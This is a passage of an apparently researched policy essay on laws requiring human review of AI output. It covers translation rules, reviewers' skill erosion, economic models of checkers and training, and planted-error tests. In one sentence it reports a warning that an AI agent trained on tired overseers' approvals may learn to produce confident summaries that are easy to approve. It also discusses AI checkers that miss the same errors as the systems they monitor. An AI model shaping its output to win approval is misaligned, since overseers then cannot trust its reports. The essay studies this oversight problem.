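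The rule also makes no exception for a shortage of translators. In an emergency, an unqualified adult may interpret a conversation until a qualified interpreter arrives, but the regulation has no equivalent exception for written texts. A hospital with no qualified Somali translator can't lawfully hand out an unreviewed translation of surgical instructions. It can wait, pay an outside agency, or have an interpreter explain the English text aloud. It can also interpret "qualified" loosely, which costs the least but doesn't produce any new experts.

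### Translators' employment and pay

Llanos-Paredes and Frey, economic historians at Oxford, studied 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google Translate became available as an app. Translator employment did worse where people used the app more. They also used a statistical method designed to separate the app's effect from other local differences, and it supported the same conclusion.

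National trends are consistent with this. According to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, growth in the number of interpreters and translators nearly stopped around 2010, and more recently their number has fallen. Their pay relative to the average peaked at roughly the same time and then declined. An essay from Convoco is more positive, reporting that the industry as a whole grew by about 10 per cent between 2012 and 2021, from $33.5 billion to $37 billion. But US consumer prices rose by about 18 per cent over that period, so the industry shrank in real terms unless the figures already allow for inflation.

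These trends make translation less attractive to students, as the pessimistic hypothesis predicts. But they are a weak test of it, because the law doesn't require human review of most translated texts. Medical translators could have done better than translators of hotel websites without changing the averages much. Enrolment in translation courses would be a better measure, since a fall would reduce the supply of reviewers years before any hospital noticed, but Llanos-Paredes and Frey measured jobs, wages and employers' demand for language skills. Convoco cites a 2024 survey in which more than 75 per cent of translators feared that generative AI would reduce their incomes, but the survey was of working translators and doesn't show whether fewer students chose the profession.

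### One reviewer in place of four translators

A mandate could keep every hospital supplied with reviewers and still eliminate most of the jobs in which translators train. Suppose a hospital group needs 50,000 words translated a day. A translator working alone produces 2,500, so the group employs 20. With translation software, one person can review 10,000 words a day, so the group needs five.

If careers last 30 years and staff are evenly spread in age, a team of 20 has to recruit two people every three years, while a team of five recruits one every six years. A university can't easily run a course in medical translation for a quarter as many students as before. A team that needs to shrink from 20 translators to five also starts with 15 too many. If it shrinks only through retirement, it won't need to hire anyone for more than 22 years. Throughout that time, an inspector would find experienced,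 qualified reviewers and no sign of a problem.

Cheaper translation might instead lead hospitals to translate much more. If the group translated four times as many words, it would need 20 people again. This is plausible because about half of adults with limited English report meeting a language barrier in health care, according to KFF. But all 20 would now be reviewers, so the old way of learning would not return, and the profession would depend on whether people can learn from review itself.

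### Programmers who learned with an AI assistant

The clearest experimental evidence on learning with AI comes from programming. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who regularly programmed in Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write correct solutions to both. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and Trio's concepts. Shen and Tamkin tested these skills because people need them to supervise AI-written code.

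The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67 per cent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The scores differed most on debugging, the skill closest to a reviewer's job. Participants without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how the library fails.

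The average hides large differences in how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
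| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked it one or two questions at first, but ended up having it write all the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly asked it to find or fix problems | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The two people in the top row did something close to a conscientious review, questioning the machine's work until they understood it. Those in the bottom row resemble a reviewer who asks a second AI whether the first one is right, and they were the slowest and scored lowest. If these differences hold up, whether a review job teaches the reviewer could depend on habits an employer can't easily see. Shen and Tamkin point out that the people in the top row worked almost the same way as those who had the AI write everything, except that they asked questions afterwards.

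The groups are tiny, though, and the participants chose their own methods, so the two top scorers might have done well with any method. The experiment lasted about an hour, so it can't show what a translator or radiologist would learn over five years. The randomized comparison between the AI group and the others is stronger evidence, and it suggests that newcomers who use AI without guidance learn less on average.

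### Whether reviewing builds the skill to review

*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that came closer to a real career. The researchers followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms for three months, and a randomly chosen group used an AI drafting assistant. Ninety-one lawyers completed the study, according to *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026). Outside lawyers scored the drafts without knowing who had used AI. The assistant raised quality by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90.

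On day 90 everyone also reviewed and corrected a patent text without AI. A Korean summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), reports that senior lawyers who had used the assistant scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than other seniors. Juniors (under seven years' experience) showed no average gain, although the assistant had improved their drafts more than the seniors' drafts. More of the juniors did well and more did poorly. Autor and colleagues think AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. Autor told Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, that young professionals should beware of "the illusion of competence".

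This result is worrying for review mandates because the final test measured unaided review, the skill juniors need to learn. But only 24 juniors took that test, seven of them in the group without AI, so the study could have missed a gain or loss of up to about 0.9 standard deviations. The lawyers also spent the three months drafting with AI, which is more active than approving finished text.

Other experiments have had mixed results. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reviews many of them. In one, high school students with ordinary access to ChatGPT got 48 per cent higher marks in mathematics practice but 17 per cent lower marks in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided the loss. In the study most like a checking-only job, recruiters who received a high-quality AI tool paid less attention, deferred to it and stopped improving.

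When their AI assistant broke down, call-centre workers still handled chats faster than before they had it, so they had kept some of what they learned from it. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* describes an experiment that surprised its researchers. Law students who had used AI to pull together legal materials were later better at applying the rules without its help.

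These results are compatible if people learn from AI when they still have to work something out. A translation reviewer often doesn't have to, because the software gives her a finished Spanish sentence. She would learn more if she decided what "hold" means before looking at the translation. She would also need to hear about errors she missed, since a reviewer who approves "mantenga" and never learns it was wrong will probably approve it again.

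### The supply of future verifiers

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) turns the pessimistic hypothesis into a theory of the whole economy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work. The paper's model compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. Computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automation, but the cost of verification can't fall nearly as fast because it depends on human time and experience. AI can therefore produce a growing amount of work that is too expensive for people to check.

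In Catalini and colleagues' model, people develop the expertise to verify through routine work. When firms automate entry-level work, they stop building that expertise just as it becomes more valuable, a problem the researchers call the "Missing Junior Loop". Senior staff add to the problem by turning what they know into training data for the systems that will replace them, which the researchers call the "Codifier's Curse". A translator who changes "mantenga" to "deje de tomar", for example, has given the developer an example the software lacked. Firms also have an incentive to release unchecked output, because they keep the profit while others bear much of the harm.

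A review mandate addresses that incentive by barring a hospital from sending out the unchecked instructions. It does not directly restore junior work, and it may strengthen the Codifier's Curse by requiring experts to produce corrections. Better software would harm fewer patients, but it would also make fewer errors for new reviewers to learn from.

Catalini and colleagues think society can counter these forces by expanding verification along with AI. They recommend better tools for observing what AI systems do, liability rules that make firms pay for rare but serious harm, and practice on simulated cases. Observation tools help each expert check more, but employers then need to train fewer experts. Liability gives a hospital a reason to employ a good reviewer, though it may hire one from another hospital rather than train its own. Of the three, simulated practice most directly replaces the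 lost junior work.

It is also the basis of the main objection to the theory, that people may not need routine work to become experts. Much of that work teaches little. A translator who has already translated hundreds of appointment reminders learns almost nothing from another. Gan and Gan accept that simulations and designed exercises could replace routine production, and they cite medical education research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional training did. Yao describes a similar result in chess, where training against computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players.

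Unlike a chess player, who learns at the end of each game whether she won, a translator needs someone to tell her whether a sentence is right. Translation is still well suited to simulated practice because hospitals have archives of documents that people translated before the software arrived. A trainee could translate one unaided, compare her version with the original translator's, and then look for errors that a teacher had planted in a third version. Gan and Gan caution that exercises may not cover the range of cases people meet in routine work. An archive would also lack the newest kinds of machine error.

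This kind of practice doesn't arise by itself. Yao gives the example of robotic surgery, where an expert at the console needs less help from trainees. The approved ways of learning stopped working, and only some trainees found other ways.

Employment figures show some signs that fewer people are getting the junior jobs in which they could become experts. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) found that US employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while it grew by about 10 per cent in the least exposed. But large law firms have not clearly cut junior hiring, and Wallsten (2026), in *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, found only a small decline in the use of research assistants in economics. The share of working papers that thanked a research assistant fell from 40 per cent before ChatGPT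 to 37 per cent after. Wallsten warns that papers appear long after the research, so the figures may not yet reflect the newest tools.

Firms may also be slow to notice if their ability to train and review declines. Rohde (2026) argues in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* that plausible AI output hides the decline by making an organisation look as capable as before. Rohde offers no new data, but the hospital group with 15 surplus translators could easily miss such a decline.

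### Who pays for the training

The work juniors produced used to cover much of the cost of training them. Suppose a translation agency employs a junior for $50,000 a year and her drafts save it $40,000 in fees to freelancers, so training her costs $10,000 a year. Software can now produce the same drafts for $500, so her work saves only $500 and training her costs $49,500. Three years of training now costs $148,500 instead of $30,000.

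A review mandate makes a trainee more valuable once she qualifies, but the agency that trained her may not benefit, because a hospital that trained nobody can offer her a higher salary. If every employer therefore waits for another to do the training, all of them face a shortage. Higher pay could persuade students to cover the cost of training themselves, though few can afford three years of unpaid practice. The translation rule makes language help free to patients, which leaves health-care organisations to pay for the reviewer, but it doesn't mention training.

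### Exams without AI

A strict credential can preserve practice that the job no longer provides. Mammography law, for example, requires new readers to complete 240 supervised examinations before they may work alone. An exam can also preserve practice indirectly, if candidates have to practise unaided to pass.

Yao looked for this effect in competitive programming, using data from 2018 to 2025 on 10,419 users of Codeforces, an open practice site where people can in effect use AI freely. Some also competed in two international contests that ban AI and admit entrants through qualifying rounds. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so relied on indirect signs, such as solving more problems on the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections.

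Among users who hadn't reached the contests, those with stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly. Their gain was about 18 rating points smaller, or 6 per cent of the group's average gain, for each standard deviation increase in those signs. Contestants showed no clear slowdown. Among those who had started in the AI era, a larger shift towards AI-style practice went with higher team scores in finals without AI. Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds admit people who use AI to help them practise and exclude those who have it do the exercises for them.

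The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The difference between the two groups is barely statistically significant, and university coaching could explain some of it. Yao suspects that medical board and bar exams would also separate the two kinds of learner, but hasn't tested this. The study also can't show whether the contests changed how people practised or only selected those who would have practised well anyway. This matters for the supply of reviewers because an exam that only selects will keep out weak candidates without producing more strong ones. If too few pass, hospitals will press for an easier exam.

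### The missing evidence on mandates

None of these studies measures what a review mandate does to the supply of experts. The experiments changed people's access to AI while the law stayed the same, and the employment studies compared places or occupations by their use of AI or exposure to it. Gan and Gan similarly conclude that no existing evidence isolates how a change in people's routine work affects the errors they can later find unaided.

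Researchers could study the translation rule by comparing medical translators with translators of commercial texts. They could follow both groups from before 2024, when the health department adopted the current regulation, and record their pay, the number of trainees and how well new entrants translate without software. The comparison would be imperfect because some hospitals may have employed reviewers well before 2024. Slator, a news site for the language industry, reported on an earlier text from the department that allowed machine translation only if a qualified translator reviewed and edited it.

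A rise in medical translators' pay could mean that the mandate was drawing students into the profession, or that the last people who had learned by translating were retiring. Researchers would have to count and test trainees, as well as track pay, to tell which was happening.

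## Proposals for keeping review effective when experts are scarce

Proposals to protect reviewers' skill assume that a skilled reviewer can do what the law requires, which Ben Green of the University of Michigan disputes. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as GDPR Article 22 does. Fourteen stress that officials keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm. Seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining the term.

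Green argues that three kinds of policy fail: bans on solely automated decisions, requirements that people have discretion, and requirements that their involvement be meaningful. Nominal review is enough to avoid a ban. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and most of the evidence suggests they don't. London police officers overseeing live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Policies on meaningful involvement often rely on explanations, but in several experiments explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it.

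Green also objects that a mandate makes a bad algorithm look safe. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. In Green's view, the people who chose the system were more responsible than the officers who used it.

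Green would make agencies justify each use of an algorithm before it starts. The agency would write a report on whether the use is acceptable, how far the decision depends on individual judgement, and how reliable the algorithm is. If people will oversee the algorithm, the agency would also need evidence that they can. It would run experiments with members of the public, then with practitioners, and keep monitoring after launch. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report. The housing office would have to show, before using its software, that officials decide claims better with it than without it.

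### Replies to Green

People can oversee algorithms effectively in some cases. In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists dismissed about 400 of the software's most serious warnings, and the screening still found more cancers than standard reading. Green also cites child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Much of the evidence that human review fails involves predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which reviewers cannot verify from the case file. They can verify some other outputs, such as an income figure that an official can compare with the payslip.

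Other critics would keep human oversight but change the conditions it operates under. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* calls it a necessary safeguard that currently rests on problematic assumptions about human judgement. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) want policymakers to regulate the whole system of people and machines instead of carelessly adding a person. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* starts from the possibility that overseers lack competence or have harmful incentives. Green could accept most of this, because evidence that oversight works would have to cover the whole system.

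A practical objection is that gathering the evidence takes up the time of experts who are already scarce. An agency with three qualified reviewers can't run a convincing trial on them. Several agencies could share a trial of the same software, although Green notes that people's responses depend on local details.

A trial before launch also tests people who learned the work without the software, and their skill may decline later. Green's plan includes monitoring overrides, but an override rate doesn't measure skill. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argued for testing while the Act was still a proposal, but the final Act doesn't require it.

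### How a better checker weakens its human backup

Gan and Gan's economic model shows why an organisation with a good checker may choose to stop paying for practice. The organisation's staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker that sometimes fails. The model measures how well they can tell faulty work from sound work with a number called d′ (pronounced "d prime"). A d′ of zero means they can't tell the difference. The evidence from each source adds up in squares:

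d′² = baseline + skill + checker

The baseline is what people without special training can see, set at 0.25. The checker contributes 2.25, 6.25 or 16, depending on how good it is, and nothing when it fails. If reviewers wrongly flag 5 per cent of sound work, the share of errors they detect is

detection = Φ(d′ − 1.645)

where Φ converts a distance on the normal curve into a share between 0 and 1.

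Under the formula, skill adds less to detection when the checker is better. Raising skill from 1 to 2 raises detection by about 14 percentage points with no checker, 9 points with the weakest checker, and only 0.2 points with the strongest. While the strongest checker works, the organisation gets almost nothing for the money it spends on practice.

In the model, skill fades by 15 per cent each period unless practice or training replaces it. The organisation chooses how much of each to pay for, weighing the cost against the harm from missed errors. It expects the checker to be unavailable a fifth of the time in the long run. The table shows simulated results for three such organisations after the checker has worked for a long time.

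| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Skill | Detection while it works | Detection when it first fails | Detection ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

On the day the checker fails, the organisation that had the strongest checker does little better than people with no special training, who would detect 12.6 per cent. All three organisations start rebuilding immediately, so most of the gap between them closes within ten periods.

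Over a long run of good and bad periods, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8 per cent of errors, compared with 15.0 per cent for the one with the weakest. But during interruptions, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 41.3 per cent and the one with the weakest misses 23.0 per cent. A company may reasonably accept that trade-off, while a regulator concerned about rare disasters may not.

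The result is worse when others bear most of the harm. If an organisation with the middle checker bears only 30 per cent of the damage from its errors, its detection at the first failure drops from 50 to 23 per cent. Many employers that use AI are in a similar position, because borrowers or patients suffer much of the loss.

The model depends mainly on the assumption that the checker and the reviewer contribute separate evidence, and that one's evidence can substitute for the other's. Some tools instead make experts more valuable, and cheap training could keep skills from fading. The colonoscopy study in Poland found that unaided detection got worse after AI was introduced, but it couldn't establish the cause. Gan and Gan propose giving a tool to teams in random order and repeatedly testing them without it.

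### The reserve that covers a training delay

An organisation may promise to retrain its reviewers if the checker fails, but training takes time. In one example, Gan and Gan assume that the work requires a skill level of 1, that reviewers lose 10 per cent of their skill each period, and that new training takes effect only four periods after the failure. Reviewers must therefore rely on their existing skill for the period of the failure and the next three.

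If they start at exactly 1, they fall to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729, and are below the requirement for three of the four periods. To still have 1 in the last of them, they must start with

1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.372

or 37 per cent more than the work requires on the first day. The reserve grows quickly as conditions worsen. With a loss of 20 per cent per period it is 1.95, and with a delay of eight periods instead of four it is 2.09.

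A hospital with a steady flow of trainees needs a smaller reserve than one that plans to recruit in an emergency. If enough trainees qualify to add 0.1 to the team's skill each period, they exactly replace what is lost, and a starting level of 1 is enough. The calculation also covers staff who leave, because a departure reduces the team's skill just as forgetting does.

### Testing a detection floor with planted errors

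A rule could define the required skill as a minimum rate of detecting errors. For example, a bank's loan officers might have to find 80 per cent of specified errors without the software while wrongly flagging no more than 10 per cent of sound files. The limit on false alarms prevents officers from meeting the standard by flagging every file.

Suppose the tester prepares 100 files with planted errors and 100 sound ones. One loan officer flags 80 of the faulty files and 10 of the sound ones. A colleague flags 90 of the faulty files but also 40 of the sound ones. Gan and Gan calculate d′ from such results as

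d′ = z(share of errors found) − z(share of sound files flagged)

where z is the inverse of Φ. The first officer scores 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12, which just meets the floor, and her colleague scores 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53. The colleague catches more errors but is worse at telling the files apart, and in a real office she would send many sound applications for a needless second look.

Even with 200 files, the gap between the two officers could be due to chance. Gan and Gan calculate that a test of this size can show whether their organisation with the middle checker is far below a demanding minimum, but can't reliably detect the loss of skill over one period. More sound files help most where false alarms are rare.

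The bank should also test the checker alone and the officers using it. The model predicts that officers with the middle checker will detect 91.1 per cent of errors. If they detected only 80 per cent in the test, they might be deferring to the checker or relying on the same clues as it does. Retesting the checker on recent work can reveal a loss of accuracy before anyone reports a fault.

Planting good test errors is harder than it seems. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first set was so easy that Litvak had to start again. Every system missed the same seven errors in the final set, all of them omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. A test for loan officers should also include files with something missing, not only files with something wrong.

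Litvak did not check whether the AI reviewers' other complaints were justified. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested a different AI checker for both false alarms and missed mistakes. People confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes it reported, or 83 per cent, and it found 60 per cent of 90 planted mistakes. Measuring both is closer to what a floor requires, although a planted-error test does not show whether a checker can find kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

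In the model, organisations with either of the two weaker checkers already meet a floor of 50 per cent during interruptions, so it adds nothing to their costs. For the organisation with the strongest checker, it raises costs by about 15 per cent. A 90 per cent floor would require the organisation with the middle checker to have more than three times its present skill. Where reviewers are scarce, regulators would have to choose a floor that enough people can reach, or phase in a higher one as training expands.

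### Practice, staffing and training

Setting a minimum standard of competence for reviewers doesn't supply people who meet it. The table compares the main proposals for getting more from a country's existing reviewers, adding more reviewers, or managing without them.

| Proposal | Main cost | When it could help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required unaided practice | Reviewers' working time | Within months | People can log hours and still lose skill |
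| Staffing minimum | Salaries | Within months if qualified people exist | Counts people rather than ability |
| Publicly funded training | Public money | After years | Graduates may choose other work |
| Support for overseers | Slower work, closer monitoring | Within weeks | Adds no new experts |
| Second AI as checker | Computing, usually cheap | Almost at once | May miss the same errors as the first AI |
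| Suspending the use | Delay for the people affected | At once | Waiting can do harm too |

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out that AI now does work that overseers would otherwise do. Required practice would give some of that work back to them. Gan and Gan would adapt three parts of the rules for reactor operators: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular test without the tool, and supervised work for anyone who falls short. They would base the minimum on how well people must detect errors rather than on hours.

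Having reviewers practise deciding claims unaided makes a shortage worse at first. The housing office in the opening example needed 143 full-time reviewers. If each spent 5 per cent of working time on practice that didn't add to the office's output, it would need 151. The office could recover some of this time by having reviewers practise on real claims, which somebody has to decide anyway.

Staffing minimums are easier to inspect, but an adequate total can still leave too few people in one role. Gan and Gan give the example of ICLR, an AI research conference. Between 2024 and 2025 its submissions rose by 60 per cent and its list of reviewers more than doubled. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept, rose by only 32 per cent, so each had more papers to handle.

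A minimum time per case might protect quality better. Naito cites research showing that when patent examiners got fewer hours per application after a promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Naito would also limit the work coming in, by charging for or capping submissions according to features anyone can count, such as pages and claims. Under Naito's assumed figures, these limits delay overload by a median of three years compared with hiring, training and better tools alone. They could suit a patent office but not a hospital, which can't refuse patients whose scans are long.

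Publicly funded training would address the problem that each employer waits for others to train people. At $49,500 per trainee per year, the figure in the translation example, a government could support 100 trainees at a time for just under $5 million a year. With a three-year course, about 33 translators would qualify each year. This looks cheap compared with the harm from mistranslated medical instructions, but the first graduates would arrive only after three years. Some might then choose better-paid work, so the government could require a period of service in return for the training. Public training would work best combined with required practice, because jobs that involve only checking would not maintain graduates' skills.

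### Support for overseers

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because approving an AI agent's actions all day weakens the attention and skill that good oversight requires. They also warn of a feedback loop in which an agent trained on the approvals of tired overseers may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve.

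One proposal is for developers to slow overseers down at important moments. An overseer might have to write down her decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what evidence would change her mind. The agent could finish a unit of work and present all its changes together, so she makes one careful judgement instead of forty hurried ones. Automatic checks could handle whatever doesn't need human judgement.

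Under these proposals, employers would give overseers breaks, rotate them between assisted and unaided work, and have them practice regularly without AI. They would remove targets that reward volume and bar people from overseeing output they benefit from approving. They would also plant known errors in the AI agent's work and give anyone who missed them a break, a different task or retraining.

Most of these measures cost little and help the reviewers an organisation already has. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring overseers is workplace surveillance, and that a manager could later use the data in performance reviews. Overseers may also learn to game the monitoring, for example by leaving a file open for five minutes to look as though they read it. People tend to dislike interfaces that reduce their reliance on AI, which gives developers a commercial reason not to build them.

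Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions the user must authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't show that their proposed measures work. Studies support several of the measures individually, but the full combination still needs to be tested, and planting errors for reviewers to find would be a good way to do that.

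### A second AI as checker

An AI reviewer costs far less than a person. In Litvak's test, the best system found 71 of the 100 planted errors for about 30 cents a paper. Pooling every system's findings raised the total to 93, so using several systems can catch some of the errors that one misses. But the choice of system matters. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the best systems found more than 80 per cent of the general errors planted in scientific papers, while two others found less than 3 per cent.

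The checker also needs enough time and information. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI model on drafts that each contained one wrong figure. The model caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32 per cent with one, 48 per cent with three and all of them with nine. An organisation that limited lookups to save money would have machine review in name only.

Ghanem raises the most serious objection to using one AI system to check another: two systems with similar training may make the same mistakes. Suppose the first AI makes 100 errors, and the second misses 10 per cent of the errors that a tester plants independently. One might expect the second to miss 10 of the 100, but if the first AI's errors look normal to it, it might miss 40, four times as many. Ghanem proposes measuring this ratio of actual to expected misses for each pair of systems. Buying the checker from another company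 is not enough to prevent the problem, because both companies may have trained on the same public text.

Ghanem doesn't require a human for every check, because other kinds of tool can also be independent. A conventional program that compares each income figure with the tax record won't share a language model's tendencies, though it can catch only the errors its rules cover.

Naito objects that an AI checker must be verified too, and that a person who relies on an unverified one certifies work nobody has reviewed. This is a good argument against an untested checker, but it is weaker against one that regularly passes tests with planted errors, since human reviewers also make mistakes and few laws require anyone to test them.

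Combining review of AI-flagged cases with ordinary review may be safer than using either alone. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on US food-aid payments. When the AI flagged only 60 per cent of the errors it was able to detect, reviewing flagged cases alone brought 17 jurisdictions to the target error rate. Adding ordinary review, which can find errors in unflagged cases, raised that number to 25.

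### Suspending a use

If no qualified reviewer is available, the organisation could stop using the AI until it finds one. American mammography law already has this effect, since only qualified people may read mammograms. A general rule of this kind would give employers a strong reason to hire and train reviewers. It would work best where waiting does little harm, as in decisions about promotions.

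Waiting mainly harms other people. With 100 reviewers, the housing office could properly check 7,000 of its 10,000 claims a day. If it held back the rest, 60,000 people would be waiting after 20 working days. It could instead check every refusal and let the software's awards go out unreviewed, provided at least 3,000 of each day's recommendations were awards. Some people would receive money they weren't entitled to, but nobody would lose a home because of an unchecked refusal.

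Gan and Gan treat suspension as the extreme form of accepting more false alarms. If the organisation with the strongest checker accepts false alarms on 20 per cent of sound work instead of 5 per cent, its detection rate on the first day of a failure rises from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent, even though the checker is no more skilled. A hospital could plan for this by deciding in advance which work it will delay and which it will send elsewhere.

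### When review makes results worse

Some tasks may be done better without a reviewer. Suppose an official catches 60 per cent of the software's errors but also reverses 5 per cent of its correct decisions. The table shows the result for 2,000 claims.

| Software's error rate | Errors before review | Errors she misses | Correct decisions she reverses | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 300 | 120 | 85 | 205 |
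| 5% | 100 | 40 | 95 | 135 |

Her ability is the same in both cases. With the worse software she removes almost a third of the errors, and with the better software she adds more than a third. Review reduces the number of errors only if

p × h > (1 − p) × f

where p is the software's error rate, h is the share of errors she catches, and f is the share of correct decisions she reverses. In this example the two sides are equal at an error rate of about 7.7 per cent. As software improves, a reviewer has to become more careful about overruling it just to avoid doing damage.

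Experiments show that human review can make decisions worse. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, conclude from a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments that a person and an AI working together often do worse than the better of the two would alone. They caution that results varied widely and that most of the experiments used simpler systems than today's. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can introduce its own errors and bias. Green would leave a decision mainly or entirely to an algorithm if the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, because too much human involvement could lower the decision's quality.

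The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If missing one of the software's errors does ten times as much harm as reversing a correct decision, the official's review is worthwhile until the software's error rate falls below about 0.8 per cent. She would also do less damage if her doubts led to a second look instead of an immediate reversal.

Naito argues that a low error rate isn't enough, because the absolute number of serious failures is what matters. If the error rate falls from 4 to 2 per cent but decisions rise from 10,000 to 30,000, errors increase from 400 to 600. The total matters to whoever has to deal with the consequences. But a higher total doesn't show that adding a reviewer would help, and if the extra 20,000 people would otherwise have had no decision, they may still be better off.

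The more fundamental reply is that review has purposes besides accuracy. Crootof and colleagues list other roles for the human in the loop, including resilience, justification, dignity and accountability. Sterz and colleagues mention human autonomy and liability as possible aims. A man refused housing support may reasonably want a person to hear him and explain the decision, even if that person is no more accurate than the software. A city may want officials who can still decide claims during a long computer failure.

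Dignity, resilience and accountability are good reasons to keep people involved, but weaker reasons to have someone approve every output. An official who approves forty outputs in a morning doesn't hear from the people affected and learns little about deciding claims. Offering a hearing on request would do more for dignity, and having officials regularly decide claims without AI would do more for resilience. Holding the reviewer accountable can also be unfair. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns against making a scapegoat of someone for failures outside that person's control. The manager who chose the software may be the better person to hold responsible.

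An organisation that drops review still needs experts to check that the software remains accurate. If they examined 2,000 decisions and found 20 errors, the true error rate would probably be between 0.6 and 1.5 per cent. At ten minutes a decision, the audit would take 333 hours, a third of the time the housing office would need for one day of full review. The office would have to repeat the audit after major updates and keep enough people who can still decide a claim without the software.
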